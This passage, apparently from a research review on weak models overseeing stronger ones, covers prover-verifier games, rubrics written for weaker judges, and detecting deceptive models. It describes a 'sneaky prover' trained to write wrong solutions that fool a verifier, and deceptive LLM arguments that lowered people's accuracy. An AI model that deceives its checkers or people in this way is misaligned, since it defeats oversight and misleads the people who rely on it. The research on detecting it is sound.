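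The agents could often tell good advice from bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate each suggested action from −1 to 1, every model's average rating was below zero for harmful suggestions and above zero for helpful ones. Using these ratings to estimate how far an agent should trust its adviser recovered much of the lost performance. A reader could rate retrieved lessons the same way, although a weak reader's ratings would be less reliable.

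People are also easy to influence, toward both right and wrong answers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that truthful arguments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 raised participants' accuracy by 12.2 and 8.3 points. Deceptive arguments from the same models lowered it by 15.1 and 17.5 points.

### Training a strong model to write what a weak one can check

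One response is to train the strong model to write so that its mistakes are easier to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied this at OpenAI with school arithmetic problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became long and hard to follow. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

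Their alternative has a large prover and a small verifier. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. As the helpful prover, it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. As the sneaky prover, it tries to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. An ideal result would meet two conditions:

- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
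- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind.

Training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples that include earlier sneaky solutions. The prover then learns from this reward:

reward = r · v, when v is above 0

reward = −1, otherwise

Here v is how far the verifier's score for a solution lies above the average for that problem, and r is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and −1 if it doesn't. A correct solution that scores 0.8 above average therefore earns 0.8 for the helpful prover and −0.8 for the sneaky one.

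Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. People also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly, even though training used only the small model's verdicts. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people caught fewer of them, but that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The verifier worked when it had between about one-thousandth and one-sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, and that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They didn't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

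The helpful prover wrote readable solutions but was less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, a loss called the legibility tax. To avoid this loss, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between a solver, which learns to find correct solutions, and a separate translator, which rewrites them in a form the verifier can check. The paper reports stable training without the loss of accuracy.

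A memory writer does something similar when it turns its own trajectory into a lesson. The trained coaches described earlier learned from a frozen reader's success, but they had no sneaky counterpart, so the reader never learned to reject bad advice. Adding a sneaky coach would require training the reader or a separate verifier. It would also require known answers, which Kirchner and colleagues used to check each solution.

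### Rubrics from a strong model for a weaker judge

Memory guidance and oversight overlap when a strong model writes a rubric, a list of things to check, for a weaker frozen judge. The rubric goes into the judge's prompt, just as a lesson goes into a reader's prompt.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested rubrics written by Claude Opus and applied by the weaker Claude Sonnet, along with some written by hand. The judge passed or failed 72 reports about weaknesses in test environments, 24 of them correct and 48 flawed. Depending on the rubric's requirements, it passed between about 4% and 96% of the correct reports. Changing the judge model usually moved the result by only a few points.

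Several judges can agree and still all be wrong, because they follow the same rubric. Their agreement shows that the rubric is clear enough to apply consistently, but not that its criteria are the right ones.

A weak judge can learn to apply explicit criteria well. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), accuracy on individual criteria rose from 37.0% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 88.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model. After training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 90.2%. That test used a yes-or-no format.

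Criteria that require taste or expertise are harder to apply. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used rubrics to compare expert human writing with a model's writing in three fields. Strong judges detected a difference, and a rubric developed with one strong judge also worked with another. Weak judges couldn't detect the difference even with the rubric.

A weak rubric writer can also make a judge less accurate. *RubricBench* (2026) found that model judges chose the better of two answers less accurately with rubrics they had written themselves than with rubrics written by people. More computing time didn't close the gap.

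Whether a judge can detect an error in a rubric depends on the kind of error. Suppose a strong model writes three checks for the museum's split bookings: every group has ten people or fewer, the group sizes add up to the original party, and every group has the new date. Using these checks, a small judge can catch a group of eleven or a missing visitor. It could also notice if two checks contradicted each other, or if one conflicted with a rule it already knew.

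If the rubric omits arrival times, the judge will pass a booking that sends ten pupils at 10 a.m. and the other four at 4 p.m. If the rubric gives the group limit as nine, the judge will reject a valid group of ten. The judge can find that error only with other evidence, such as the manual or a record showing that the software accepted the group. Telling the judge to think harder about the same three checks won't supply this evidence.

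Examples with known verdicts can show a rubric's writer where its standard is wrong. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Opus revised a rubric after seeing 36 labelled reports and the judge's verdicts on them. It made advice on fixing the weaknesses optional and added a check that the report mentioned every other real weakness. The judge's mistakes guided these changes, much as a reader's failures show a memory writer which lesson to change.

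*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) evaluates a strong model without labelled examples, scoring it by how much its statements help a weaker model make predictions. A deceptive statement makes the prediction worse, so it gets a low score. A memory's tests also measure the effect on a weaker model, but they require knowing the correct answer. In the experiments, weaker models could identify a more advanced deceptive model, although the method did poorly in some subjects, including the humanities and general knowledge.
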